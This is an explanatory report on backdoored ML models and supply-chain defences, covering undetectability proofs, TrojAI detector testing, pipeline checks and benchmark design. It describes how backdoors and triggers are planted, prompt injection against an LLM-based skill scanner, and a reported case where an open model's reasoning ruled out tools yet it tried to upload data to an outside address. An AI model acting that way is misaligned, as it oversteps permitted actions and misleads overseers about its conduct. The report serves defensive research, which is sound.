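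This result is about reconstructing the rule from inputs already known to contain the trigger, and someone checking a finished model rarely has any. It does not guarantee that the checker can detect a poisoned model.

Even a provably undetectable backdoor may be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the 2022 cosine networks, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model more effectively than the backdoor does.

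Later work has moved closer to the models people use. Bogdanov and colleagues report that Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended undetectable backdoors to some language models, but that the method is far from practical and even the honest models in the proof must contain deliberately scrambled code. Choudhary and colleagues (2026) proved a result for already-trained image classifiers, using an assumption related to the one for ReLU networks. All these proofs describe what happens as the security parameter grows, so they don't show whether a particular detector would fail on a particular model.

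### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether the model has one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To add 27 and 35 safely, the user picks a random number, say 81. The program gives 27 + 81 = 08 and 35 − 81 = 54, and then 08 + 54 = 62, the right answer. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so repeating the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes errors very rare. The user never asks the program for 27 + 35 directly, so a wrong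 answer planted there does no damage.

When a model's correct answers nearly follow a linear formula, Goldwasser and colleagues query the model at two random points on a straight line through the input of interest. They extrapolate from those two answers to estimate the answer at that input, repeat this several times and take the median. An attacker who has corrupted the model only around certain inputs has little influence on the result, because the random points rarely fall there. An earlier suggestion was to average the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input, which is less secure because the attacker may have corrupted the model everywhere near that input.

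The method needs only queries to the model and makes no assumption about how the attacker built it, but it magnifies the model's ordinary errors. With 1,000 input values, the basic version guarantees an answer within 1 unit only if the original model is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. The correct answers must also follow a suitable pattern, and the proofs cover linear formulas, polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that recognising stop signs or writing code fits any of these patterns.

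### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) considers a defender who examines each input as the model receives it. The trigger is a randomly chosen input. The attacker then changes the model's answer on that input while changing at most a small share ε of answers overall. The defender sees a model and an input and must decide whether the input is the trigger.

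With unlimited computing power, the defender nearly always succeeds if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of the given type can label in every possible way. The defender trains several new models on the suspect model's answers and checks whether most of them agree with it on the input in question. A sufficiently rare backdoor seldom affects the training examples, so the new models tend to give the answer the model gave before the backdoor was added.

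With realistic computing power, this defence works for any type of model that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. It can also be very quick for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. On random inputs, any particular answer 30 questions deep comes up about once in a billion times. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to be that deep in either the original tree or the altered one, and the original rarely goes so deep on a random input. The defender can therefore check an input just by counting the questions needed to reach its answer, because a high count suggests a backdoor.

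Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for computer programs in general, because the attacker can scramble the program so that nobody can find the altered part. Assuming a random trigger is also a serious restriction, since real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues note that undetectable backdoors would be too easy to plant if the attacker could choose the trigger. In their scrambled example, however, a defender who knew one secret used to build the original program could easily recognise the trigger.

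### Records of how a model was made

A buyer could therefore ask the supplier for evidence about the training process as well as the finished model. Childress and colleagues suggest cryptographic attestation, which attaches verifiable claims to a model, as future work. The simplest version is a digital signature on the model file, which shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. However, a dishonest supplier can sign a backdoored model.

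A more demanding record would prove that the supplier ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues explained in their 2022 paper that even this is not enough, because their attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The buyer would have to supply those numbers, or the supplier would have to prove that it drew them fairly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, as long as at least one was honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach also suits only suppliers who provide nothing but computing power, because honest training is much harder to specify in advance when the supplier contributes its own expertise.

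A simpler check should work for the networks in the theorems about visible weights, because their first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. If the buyer chooses the seed for a standard random-number generator, they can regenerate the layer and compare it with the one delivered. Any tampering will cause a mismatch. Ordinary training changes every layer, so for most models the buyer would have to repeat the training or verify a proof of it. Someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository cannot choose its random numbers and would need a record that the developer made when creating the model.

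## What does it take to build and run a combined pipeline?

Papers on detection usually begin with a model that loads without trouble and a detector already tuned to similar models. An organisation that runs its own pipeline has to arrange both. Suppose a city receives a traffic-sign classifier from a contractor as a PyTorch file and plans to convert it to ONNX, compile it with TensorRT and install it in roadside cameras. First, the city wants to compare the model's graph with the design, scan the weights, search for triggers and try to prove that no small patch works as a trigger.

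### Opening and converting the file

A detector that loads a model file to look for a backdoor can run malware hidden in the file. PyTorch's traditional format relies on pickle, Python's way of saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads it. This kind of attack needs no trigger and doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Childress and colleagues include models carrying malware on Hugging Face in February 2024 in their list of recent supply-chain incidents.

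The city should copy the file to an isolated machine and record its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It can then load the file in PyTorch's restricted mode, which accepts only weights and a few harmless kinds of object, and save the weights in a format such as safetensors, which holds only numbers and their labels. If the model comes with its own Python code, somebody has to read that code or rebuild the design without it. An ONNX file contains no Python, but it may use custom operations that need extra software, and the city could refuse those.

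Attackers can also compromise the software that runs the checks. Childress and colleagues mention a December 2022 attack on an outside package used by PyTorch's nightly test versions. A pipeline should use fixed versions of its tools and install updates only after checking them.

The city now has three versions of one model, because the trigger search uses PyTorch, the graph comparison uses ONNX and the cameras use TensorRT. The city has to hash each version and record which one each test result applies to. After every conversion, it can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 pictures. Differences in the fourth decimal place of the scores are probably rounding. If the two versions classify the sign differently in 50 of the pictures, the cause may well be a mistake in preparing the pictures, such as scaling brightness from 0 to 1 for a version that takes 0 to 255. Agreement on all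 1,000 pictures does not rule out a backdoor added during conversion.

### Running the detectors in isolation

TrojAI's test system is a well-documented example to follow for the next step. NIST had made the models itself, so the untrusted software it isolated was the detectors, which outside teams had written. The city's risk is a malicious model instead, but the same isolation would protect against it.

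As Reese and colleagues describe it, each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that should run the same way on any suitable machine. NIST used the container system Singularity because it doesn't require administrator rights. The server ran each container offline in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no access to the rest of the system. Each virtual machine had ten processor cores, 128 GB of memory and one graphics processor (GPU) to itself. According to NIST, the models were read-only, so a detector could not alter them. The server accepted no incoming connections. It fetched new submissions itself and copied the results out when a run ended.

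Two of the six original virtual machines formed a small trial server, where teams could run a detector on a few public models with a short time limit. They needed it because, as Reese and colleagues note, research code is often written to run under its author's supervision. A detector might stop at a layer its author had never seen, or look for a file that exists only on the author's computer. Debugging was still slow, because the system checked for new submissions only about every ten minutes and teams had to wait for the next cycle to read their error messages. The NIST leaderboard had separate columns for containers that failed to start and for results that the server could not read.

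Sending the models to the teams would have avoided much of this trouble, but the teams could then have solved difficult cases by hand. NIST wanted to test detectors that work without an expert present, and a city that checks every update to its cameras would want such detectors too.

The time limit applied to a whole run. In round 2, a detector had 24 hours for 144 models, an average of ten minutes each. In round 3, it had 36 hours for 288 models, or seven and a half minutes each. A detector could spend an hour on one difficult model if it was quick with the others. The city has only one model to check, so it can let a trigger search run for days.

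### Tuning the detectors

Someone has to train a learned detector on models like the suspect one and choose its settings. TrojAI's researchers studied how much those settings matter, mainly using two strong detectors for models that locate objects in images, one from ICSI and the other from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers universities. Both detectors use gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

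The researchers varied one setting at a time and left the others at the recommended values. For each setting they tried 128 values, retrained the detector with each value, and ran it on the same 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. The table shows the share of wrong verdicts, calculated from Reese and colleagues' counts.

| Setting | ICSI | Purdue and Rutgers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features the trees may use | 20.6% | not tested |
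| Learning rate (how much each tree adds to the answer) | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Number of trees | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Fewest examples needed to split a branch | 1.4% | not tested |
| Fewest examples at the end of a branch | 1.0% | not tested |
| Amount of noise used to extract features | not tested | 6.7% |
| Number of samples used to extract features | not tested | 6.7% |

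The ICSI detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.987 on the leaderboard. But when the researchers varied the number of features, it wrongly flagged 27% of the clean models on average. The last two settings in the table seem to have made no difference. The 6.7% is exactly 1,024 verdicts, or 8 × 128, so the detector presumably misjudged the same eight models every time. The researchers' second analysis found that both detectors were highly sensitive to the learning rate, and that ICSI's was also highly sensitive to the number of features. These are the settings to tune first, at least for these two detectors.

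An earlier test examined a detector for models that screen PDF files for malware. The scores that varied most with the detector's setting tended to belong to the models it judged least accurately. With little extra effort, the city could therefore run a detector with several reasonable settings and distrust any score that changes a lot.

Detector accuracy also varies with the models being tested. Across many rounds, Reese and colleagues found that the choice of well-known design or dataset often made little difference to the detectors, but training length, learning rate and batch size did affect them. In a round with simulated robots, the detectors correctly classified 94.7% of the shallower networks and 84.4% of the deeper ones. In round 4, models with two triggers were easier to detect than models with one. The ICSI detector made more mistakes as the triggers got larger.

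Weakening the backdoor was the most worrying change. Four teams had detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC in the April 2024 language-model round, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and in the worst case were no better than guessing. Twelve models is a very small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering the median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Still, a trigger that works half the time could do a lot of harm in an agent that handles thousands of tasks, so the reference models should include some weak backdoors.

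For each new kind of model, an operator needs clean and backdoored examples trained in much the same way as the suspect model. The operator uses some to refit the detector and choose its settings, and the rest to measure its errors. NIST required official submissions to include a standard retraining function for this purpose. The city could probably train a hundred small traffic-sign classifiers, but for a large language model, making the examples could cost far more than running the detector.

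### Putting the results on one scale

The city's tools return results in different forms. The graph comparison lists unexplained operations, the trigger search gives an anomaly index, the weight scan gives a probability, and the verifier returns SAFE, UNSAFE or UNKNOWN.

Two detectors' scores may not be comparable even when they are on the same scale. TrojAI asked every team for a probability between 0 and 1. In round 12, one team submitted a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. It had the lowest cross-entropy loss of the round, 0.147, and a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another version from the same team, with more varied scores, had the highest ROC-AUC, 0.992, but a loss of 0.244. The first version's 0.92 was chosen to limit the penalty for mistakes, so averaging it with another detector's 0.92 would not give a meaningful probability.

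One solution is to run every tool on the same clean models and count how many score at least as high as the suspect. Suppose the suspect has an anomaly index of 5.1, which 3 of 200 clean classifiers match or exceed, and the weight scan gives it a probability of 0.7, which 40 of the 200 match or exceed. Flagging models at these scores would cause false alarms on 1.5% of clean models for the anomaly index and 20% for the weight scan, so the anomaly index is much stronger evidence here. With 200 clean models, the city cannot estimate rates much below 0.5%.

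Findings also need to be translated when one tool passes them to another. An operation called "Conv_17" in the ONNX file may be "layer2.0.conv1" in PyTorch, and the compiler may have merged it with an adjacent operation. The next tool can use a reconstructed trigger only if it also receives the trigger's position, its brightness scale, and the image preprocessing stage at which to add it.

The decision rule also has to deal with tools that fail. A search that ran out of time has not shown that the model is clean, and nor has a verifier that stopped at an operation it did not recognise. The city might adopt these rules before seeing any results:

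| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| A reconstructed trigger works on the compiled model | Reject |
| The graph has an unexplained branch, or either score is in the top 1% for clean models | Send to a reviewer |
| A required test crashed or ran out of time | Repeat the test; do not install the model yet |
| All required tests finished without an alarm | Install |

An UNKNOWN result from the verifier would not block installation, because the city treats the proof as a bonus. If the city required a proof, it might never install anything.

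### Reviewing an alarm

A reviewer would first reproduce the alarm on both the original and the compiled model, then consider harmless explanations, such as a natural trojan or an undocumented design change. A language model could do the first reading, though not always reliably. *AI-Infra-Guard* (Zorz, 2026) describes a scanner from Tencent that does this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and tools for AI agents. On 5,520 labelled samples, the scanner's false-positive rate ranged from 1.20% to 18.67%, depending on which language model it used.

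The skill scanner reads files that an attacker may have written, and those files can include instructions aimed at the language model reading them. Tencent's developers separate the files' text from the scanner's own instructions, and they told Zorz that this reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. The city's pipeline inspects a model rather than skills, but it faces the same danger if a language model reads the documentation, which the contractor wrote, or the names in the graph, which the contractor may have chosen.

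Even when people agree on what a model did, they may be unable to tell whether somebody planted the behaviour. In October 2026, Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* described an attempted upload by Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from Alibaba. Cohere, a Canadian company which sells its own models, had given the model a standard security exercise, writing a rule to detect malicious downloads. According to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the model's written reasoning ruled out using any tools, but it then looked for file-transfer programs on the machine and tried to upload a test string to a storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

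Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt produced a correct rule when Cohere ran it again. *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cohere could not tell whether the attempt was deliberate or left over from training.

Three days later, the security company Check Point published a follow-up, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), based on 64 replays. Wes (2026) explains in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that Check Point gave the model the recorded command up to the point where the destination should appear, then had the model complete it. The 64 completions contained 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor for stealing data would need to send it somewhere the attacker could collect it, so these results are evidence against a planted, fixed address.

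It is weaker evidence about the upload itself. As Wes points out, every replay began after the model had started the command, so the replays cannot show how often the model starts it or why. Finding out would require running the task from the beginning. If uploads occur once in 100,000 runs, a checker would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Knowing the trigger would make this much easier, but nobody knows whether there is one. Check Point sells protection for AI agents, so independent replays would be worth having.

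Wes concludes that the evidence shows an attempted unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad autonomy from the model until someone has investigated. This is a sensible way to handle alarms in general, because an operator can restrict a model based on its behaviour alone but needs evidence that someone planted a backdoor before accusing the supplier.

### Scanning a whole repository

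Checking everything on a public platform is a different job. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, examined about 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories in its first six months. It produced about 352,000 findings in 51,700 models, nearly seven per flagged model.

The figure of 352,000 is not a count of backdoors. The survey's introduction links all the findings to suspicious branches in the graph, but a later passage describes them more generally as "unsafe or suspicious" and mentions graph backdoors as one addition to the scanner. The 57 suspect ONNX graphs mentioned earlier also suggest that only a small share of the findings concern the graph. Nobody had publicly triggered the branches in those 57 graphs when the survey appeared. One of the flagged files is SoccerTwos.onnx, a publicly available model.

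If a deeper scan took ten minutes per version on one GPU, the average that TrojAI allowed in round 2, scanning the 4.47 million versions that Guardian covered would take 745,000 GPU-hours. That is about 170 GPUs running day and night for six months. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $1.5 million, which a large platform could afford.

The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed ten minutes per model. DFBScanner takes a millisecond per model, so its calculations would take 75 minutes in total, and nearly all the time would go on downloading and loading files. The older object-detection scanners average 50 hours per model and would take more than 220 million GPU-hours. Ten minutes is probably too short for a thorough trigger search on a large language model.

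Reviewers' time may cost more than computing. If a reviewer spent one hour on each of the 51,700 flagged models, the work would occupy about 29 people for a year. The GPU estimate also leaves out failed runs and the reference models needed for retuning. A platform can avoid some of these costs by using hashes to recognise identical copies and scanning each file only once.

### When the model changes

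The city will probably retrain its classifier when new signs appear and recompile it when it buys new cameras. Either step creates a new version, but the city doesn't have to repeat every test.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Weights, through fine-tuning, compression or a new adapter | Weight scan, trigger search and any proof, plus a quick graph comparison |
| Exported or compiled program | Comparison with the approved graph, and a trigger search on the new program |
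| Hardware, numerical precision or batch size | Any proof that depends on rounding |
| A detector or its settings | That detector, on every model still in use |

In every case, the city should also try all the triggers it has found in earlier versions, which takes very little time.

A reproducible build would save much of the work in the second row. A build is reproducible if the same source files and the same versions of the tools always produce exactly the same output file. When the city recompiles the approved graph, it only has to compare the hash of its program with the hash of the contractor's. The same method can check the export to ONNX. Childress and colleagues cite scans that found dormant branches in harmless designs, where tampered export tools had added them while saving the file.

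Some neural-network compilers time several versions of an operation on the machine at hand and keep the fastest, so two builds of the same model can differ even if nobody has tampered with either. To reproduce a build, the city would have to record those choices and reuse them.

A digital signature solves the smaller problem of making sure each camera runs the approved program. If the city signs the compiled program after approving it, the cameras can reject any other file, so nobody needs to test the model again at every installation.

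Some tampering survives both measures. If the city and the contractor use the same compromised compiler, their programs will match and both will contain the backdoor. Childress and colleagues trace this danger back to Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which describes a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it builds. Getting the compiler from two independent sources makes this less likely. A malicious circuit in the camera's chip would also go undetected, because every check so far examines only software. Neither measure reduces the work in the table's first row, since a reproducible build copies poisoned weights exactly and a signature then certifies the copy.

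## Why is there no standard benchmark for the model supply chain?

The city could follow all these procedures and still not know how many backdoors its pipeline misses. To find out, it would have to run the pipeline on a large set of models that resemble the ones people download, with the backdoored ones already identified. In 2025, Childress and colleagues reported that no standard benchmark of this kind existed at the scale of the supply chain. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues still described standardised testing as a growing need, although TrojAI had by then produced more than 19,000 test models.

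### What the benchmark would have to contain

A single model may circulate as a PyTorch file, an ONNX file and a compiled program, and models range from tiny classifiers to language models with many billions of parameters. A benchmark would need samples of all these formats and sizes. It would also need some backdoors in the weights, some in the graph and some only in a compiled copy. Without that mixture, it could not test whether each method catches backdoors that the others miss, which is the main reason for combining them.

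Childress and colleagues name three cases that the existing sets leave out. In one, a model has several gates that each look harmless separately. In another, the source is clean and a compiler adds the backdoor. In the third, a backdoored model is later fine-tuned for a new task, and testing it would show whether the backdoor survives.

A benchmark's clean models need as much care as its backdoored ones. TrojAI's testers trained their clean models to be as accurate as possible and reasonably resistant to adversarial examples, because a detector can easily mistake an ordinary weakness for a backdoor. Public repositories also contain badly trained and half-finished models, so a detector's false-positive rate is probably higher there than on TrojAI's clean models.

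The way testers train a benchmark's models can also favour one detection method over another. TrojAI trained models from scratch where it could, to make them more varied. Reese and colleagues found that trigger inversion worked better on such models, while weight analysis suited fine-tuned models. Public repositories contain both kinds, but weight analysis would look better on a benchmark of only fine-tuned models than on one of only models trained from scratch.

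About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, which is surely a much higher share than in a public repository. A benchmark does not have to match the real share, because testers can measure the true-positive and false-positive rates separately and then calculate the results for any share. Suppose 141 of the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI scanned, or one in 10,000, contain a backdoored model. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% would find 127 of them. With a false-positive rate of 0.6%, it would also raise about 8,500 false alarms, and only 1.5% of its alarms would be real. With a rate of 0.01%, it would raise 141 false alarms, and 47% of its alarms would be real.

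Finally, the benchmark should record the time and compute that the whole pipeline uses, including conversions, failed runs and human review, and count the models on which a pipeline reaches no verdict. Bulut cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 public checkpoints that the researchers had not edited. One flagged one checkpoint and the other flagged two, but one of them gave no verdict on 102 of the 103, so its low number of alarms means very little.

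### What the existing sets cover

TrojAI released 27 sets of models between June 2020 and December 2024. These totals come from the counts in its final report:

| Kind of model | Models | Storage (GB) | Latest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models for single tasks | 6,882 | 1,088 | August 2023 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 | 1,042 | June 2024 |
| Security models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 | 44 | December 2024 |
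| Game-playing and navigation agents | 1,912 | 61 | October 2024 |
| Object detectors | 918 | 208 | February 2023 |
| Large language models | 194 | 815 | October 2024 |

The large language models make up 1% of the collection but use a quarter of its storage. The largest has 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues list reasoning models, speech models and agents built on language models among the areas the programme did not cover.

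Childress and colleagues also review four other projects:

| Project | Main content | Backdoors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | A framework for comparing defences on standard image datasets | A few simple ones; none added by a compiler |
| TrojanZoo (2022) | Image datasets and code for backdoor research | None |
| NeurIPS trojan detection challenges | Competitions on backdoors planted through data or weights | None |
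| BackdoorLLM (2024) | Attacks on language models through prompts and fine-tuning, with evaluation scripts | None |

The survey is not entirely consistent about TrojanZoo. Another passage describes it as providing graph-level ground truth, which is hard to reconcile with its having no backdoors in the graph. Much of what these projects offer is code for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, which makes comparisons fairer but does not supply thousands of clean models from different makers.

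Some newer collections cover adapters and agents. Bulut used 1,520 fine-tuned versions of one small model, including 96 LoRA adapters. Merenciano and colleagues used 500 adapters per base model for their adapter detector, and Syros and colleagues made poisoned checkpoints for coding agents. These collections fill gaps in TrojAI's coverage, but the researchers built each one for a particular experiment, with few base models and a narrow range of attacks. Combining them would not give a benchmark, because their criteria for a working backdoor differ.

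### Did TrojAI include backdoors in the graph?

Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about TrojAI's coverage of graph backdoors. They write that TrojAI's round 15, which they date to 2024, was the first public benchmark to distribute ONNX files with hidden branches. Yet in one table of the same survey they call that coverage minimal, and in another they say TrojAI had no multi-branch or compiler-level attacks. If the first claim were right, the scores from round 15 would be valuable evidence of how well detectors find backdoors in the graph.

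TrojAI's documents show that the claim is wrong. Reese and colleagues identify round 15 as nlp-question-answering-aug2023, which Majurski (2023) announced to participants on 23 August 2023 in *nlp-question-answering-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*. The round has 360 language models that answer questions about a text. To qualify as backdoored, a model had to answer ordinary questions well and reliably give the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. The final report describes the triggers in TrojAI's text rounds as words or short phrases inserted into the input. The programme also hid all its backdoors in the weights.

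The chapter on how the testers made the models states explicitly that they left out architectural backdoors. It is better evidence than the one sentence in the final report's conclusion that lists "architectural modifications" among the things the programme explored. Childress and colleagues may have confused the rounds, since they also recommend adding new material to a future round 14 while treating round 15 as finished.

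### How many clean models are enough?

A detector that raises no false alarms on a small test, such as Microsoft's test with 13 clean models, may still raise them on other models. If its false-positive rate is *p*, the chance of no false alarms on *n* independent clean models is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 models and a rate of 0.6%, that chance is 0.994⁵⁰⁰, or just under 5%. If a test on 500 models produces no false alarms, the tester can therefore rule out rates of 0.6% and above at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates.

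The table shows, for each test size, the highest rate that remains plausible after a perfect result. The last column applies that rate to 1.41 million repositories, counting one model in each.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 554,000 |
| 500 | 0.60% | 8,400 |
| 9,600 | 0.031% | 440 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 140 |

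The first three sizes roughly match sets of clean models in TrojAI. The test set for the April 2024 language-model round had 12 models, six of them clean if the split was even. Four teams ranked all 12 perfectly, which is very unlikely to be luck, but six clean models are too few to show whether a detector would be usable on a repository. The largest round had 504 test models and 504 holdout models, about 500 of them clean in total. The whole programme had about 9,600 clean models, but they are of so many kinds that no single detector could run on all of them.

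To show that a detector's false-positive rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs to run it on about 30,000 clean models without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the tester needs about 47,000.

Papers on detectors often report a false-positive rate without this kind of limit, but Bulut's paper includes one. Before building the test models, Bulut calculated that up to 9 false alarms on 320 clean models would keep the upper limit below 5%. The detector raised 7, which gives an upper limit of 4.07%.

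These calculations assume that the clean models are a random sample of the models the detector will meet, and that one false alarm does not make another more likely. But a thousand fine-tuned versions of one base model may all share a trait that causes false alarms. Bulut accounted for this kind of dependence among models that shared a random seed by treating each group as a unit when estimating uncertainty. A benchmark should group fine-tunes by base model in the same way, because thirty thousand fine-tunes of ten base models would give a poor estimate of the false-positive rate on an eleventh.

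Measuring how many backdoors a detector finds takes far fewer models. If it finds 45 of 50 backdoors of one type, its true-positive rate for that type is probably between 78% and 97%. The survey by Childress and colleagues divides graph backdoors into 12 types, so 50 of each would make 600 models. Repeating them in several formats and sizes would increase the total, but it could still be much smaller than the number of clean models.

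### Where would the clean models come from?

One option is to train the 30,000 models, which is practical if they are small. Bulut built and checked 1,520 fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about 90 seconds each. At that rate, 30,000 would take about a month. But the larger models in TrojAI's April 2024 round averaged 12.7 GB each, and 30,000 of that size would need about 380 terabytes of storage.

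Running detectors on 30,000 models could cost more than storing them. A detector that takes ten minutes per model would need 5,000 GPU-hours, or about $10,000 at the $2 per hour assumed earlier. One that takes 50 hours per model, the average for the older object-detection scanners, would need 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost $3 million, which would make a benchmark of this size too expensive for the slowest detectors.

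Making backdoored models is also wasteful, because training does not always plant the backdoor. TrojAI had 28,235 models left over, more than it released. Some failed its accuracy standards and others were surplus. In Bulut's experiment, only 29 of the 64 models fine-tuned on hidden rules proposed by another language model passed a check that they behaved as intended.

Even models built for a test can have the wrong labels. NIST warned participants that a software bug had left four models in TrojAI's first round labelled as backdoored when they contained no trigger. Two of them were in the test set of 100 models. If 50 of the 100 were labelled backdoored, a perfect detector would have appeared to miss two, giving it a measured true-positive rate of 96%.

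A benchmark could instead take its clean models from public repositories, which would make them more realistic. However, nobody knows which public models are clean. A maker's good reputation helps, but the maker may have started from somebody else's backdoored model.

Unlabelled public models can still be used to estimate how often a detector raises false alarms. As long as backdoored models are a small minority, the share of models it flags is an approximate upper limit on its false-positive rate. For example, if a detector flags 3 of 30,000 randomly chosen public models, its false-positive rate in that sample is at most about 0.01%, and lower if any of the three has a real backdoor. The sample can't show how many backdoors the detector missed, so a benchmark would also need models with planted backdoors.

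Licences that forbid redistribution are another obstacle. Childress and colleagues also mention privacy, differences in licences between models, intermediate formats that are not open, and companies' lack of incentive to submit their models. A benchmark's organisers could avoid some of these problems by publishing a list of download addresses and file hashes instead of the models. The hashes would reveal any later change to a file, but the benchmark would lose models as their owners deleted or replaced them.

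### What happens when the answers are public?

A detector can learn the peculiarities of a particular set of models instead of the general signs of a backdoor. Reese and colleagues saw this in round 4 of TrojAI. After a poor first submission, a team that included Purdue and Rutgers submitted three versions that did very well on the public training models but badly on the hidden ones. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the programme's target. A benchmark with only public models would have ranked the previous three versions above the one that met the target.

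Hiding the test models doesn't fully solve the problem, because teams can still infer the labels from their scores. With 12 test models, a team could work out every label in 13 submissions by changing one answer at a time, which would take about a week at TrojAI's submission rate. TrojAI's holdout models guarded against this, but round 15 and the rounds on large language models had none.

A set can also make detection too easy by accident. In the April 2024 round, one trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The phrase appeared so often in the fine-tuning data that when a prompt ended in "mercury", the model always supplied the other two words. A detector could exploit this and still be bad at finding triggers planted more carefully. For later language models, the testers kept fixed trigger phrases but trained the models to respond to them less predictably, for example by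 answering the question correctly and then advertising an invented product.

Hidden test models usually become public eventually. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) lists the round 15 test set as available, and the US government's data catalogue has the round 8 holdout set under the same title. Once the models are public, outsiders can study them and look for wrong labels, but the models no longer provide a blind test of new detectors. If a detector is a language model, its training data could include the answers.

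Detectors also become too specialised for a particular kind of test, as most of TrojAI's early image detectors did. The Purdue and Rutgers team's detectors became more general. Its round 2 detectors did poorly on round 4 models, but some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 models and reasonably well on round 3 models. The team already had training models from those earlier rounds, though, so these results don't show that its detectors would recognise a new kind of attack.

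### Which proposals would help?

Childress and colleagues propose labelling the malicious operations in each test graph, mainly so that researchers can test methods for removing them. The labels would also make detection scores more informative. Five of the ten operations in the traffic-sign example belonged to the malicious branch. A scanner that reported four of those five, plus one legitimate operation, would have found 80% of the branch, and 80% of its report would be correct. If scanners were scored only on whether they called the model backdoored, this one would score the same as one that had guessed correctly.

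The survey lists labelling at scale as the main obstacle. Labelling should be manageable when the organisers insert the branches themselves, because their script can record each operation it adds. They can also add a branch to a finished model, as HiddenLayer did, instead of training a new one each time. Labelling becomes difficult when a compiler merges malicious and legitimate operations, or when an attack spreads its logic across parts of the graph that also do useful work.

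Another proposal is to recompile every entry several times and reward detectors whose verdicts stay the same. This would take little compute, since no models need training, and would test the compilation step, which most detector papers ignore. For example, the organisers could compile 200 clean models with three compilers at two optimisation settings, giving 1,200 programs. They could then make another 1,200 from the same source files with a tampered compiler. A detector that examined only the source files could do no better than guess which set a program came from. The 1,200 clean programs would still count as only 200 independent models when estimating false alarms.

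Drawing test cases from real repositories is harder to do well. Childress and colleagues suggest using Protect AI's suspicious files and the 269 ONNX files in which Küchler and colleagues found leaks between users' requests. Neither group should be labelled "backdoored", since the suspicious branches were unconfirmed and the leaks were accidental. Counting them as backdoors would reward detectors for classifying design flaws as attacks. They would be more useful as a separate category of difficult cases, in which a good detector would report the flaw without classifying it as deliberate.

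The most ambitious proposal is a yearly competition with new attacks in every round. Childress and colleagues argue that most public sets hardly change after release, so detectors that do well on them may fail against newer attacks. They include TrojAI in this criticism, which seems unfair because TrojAI released a new set every two months on average for four and a half years, with many kinds of model and trigger. Its experience suggests that new rounds expose overspecialised detectors, but also that organisers tend to vary the attacks they already know how to make, since TrojAI never added a backdoor to a graph in that time.

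A yearly competition also needs an organisation that will keep paying for it. TrojAI depended on a government programme that had its own testing staff and has since ended. Reese and colleagues expect other US research programmes to continue some of the work. The survey lists the organisers' limited time as an obstacle, and the work would include designing attacks, training models, checking labels and running outsiders' software on hidden data. A company that sells a scanner could afford this but would have a stake in the results, so a public body or a group of competing companies would be a more credible host.
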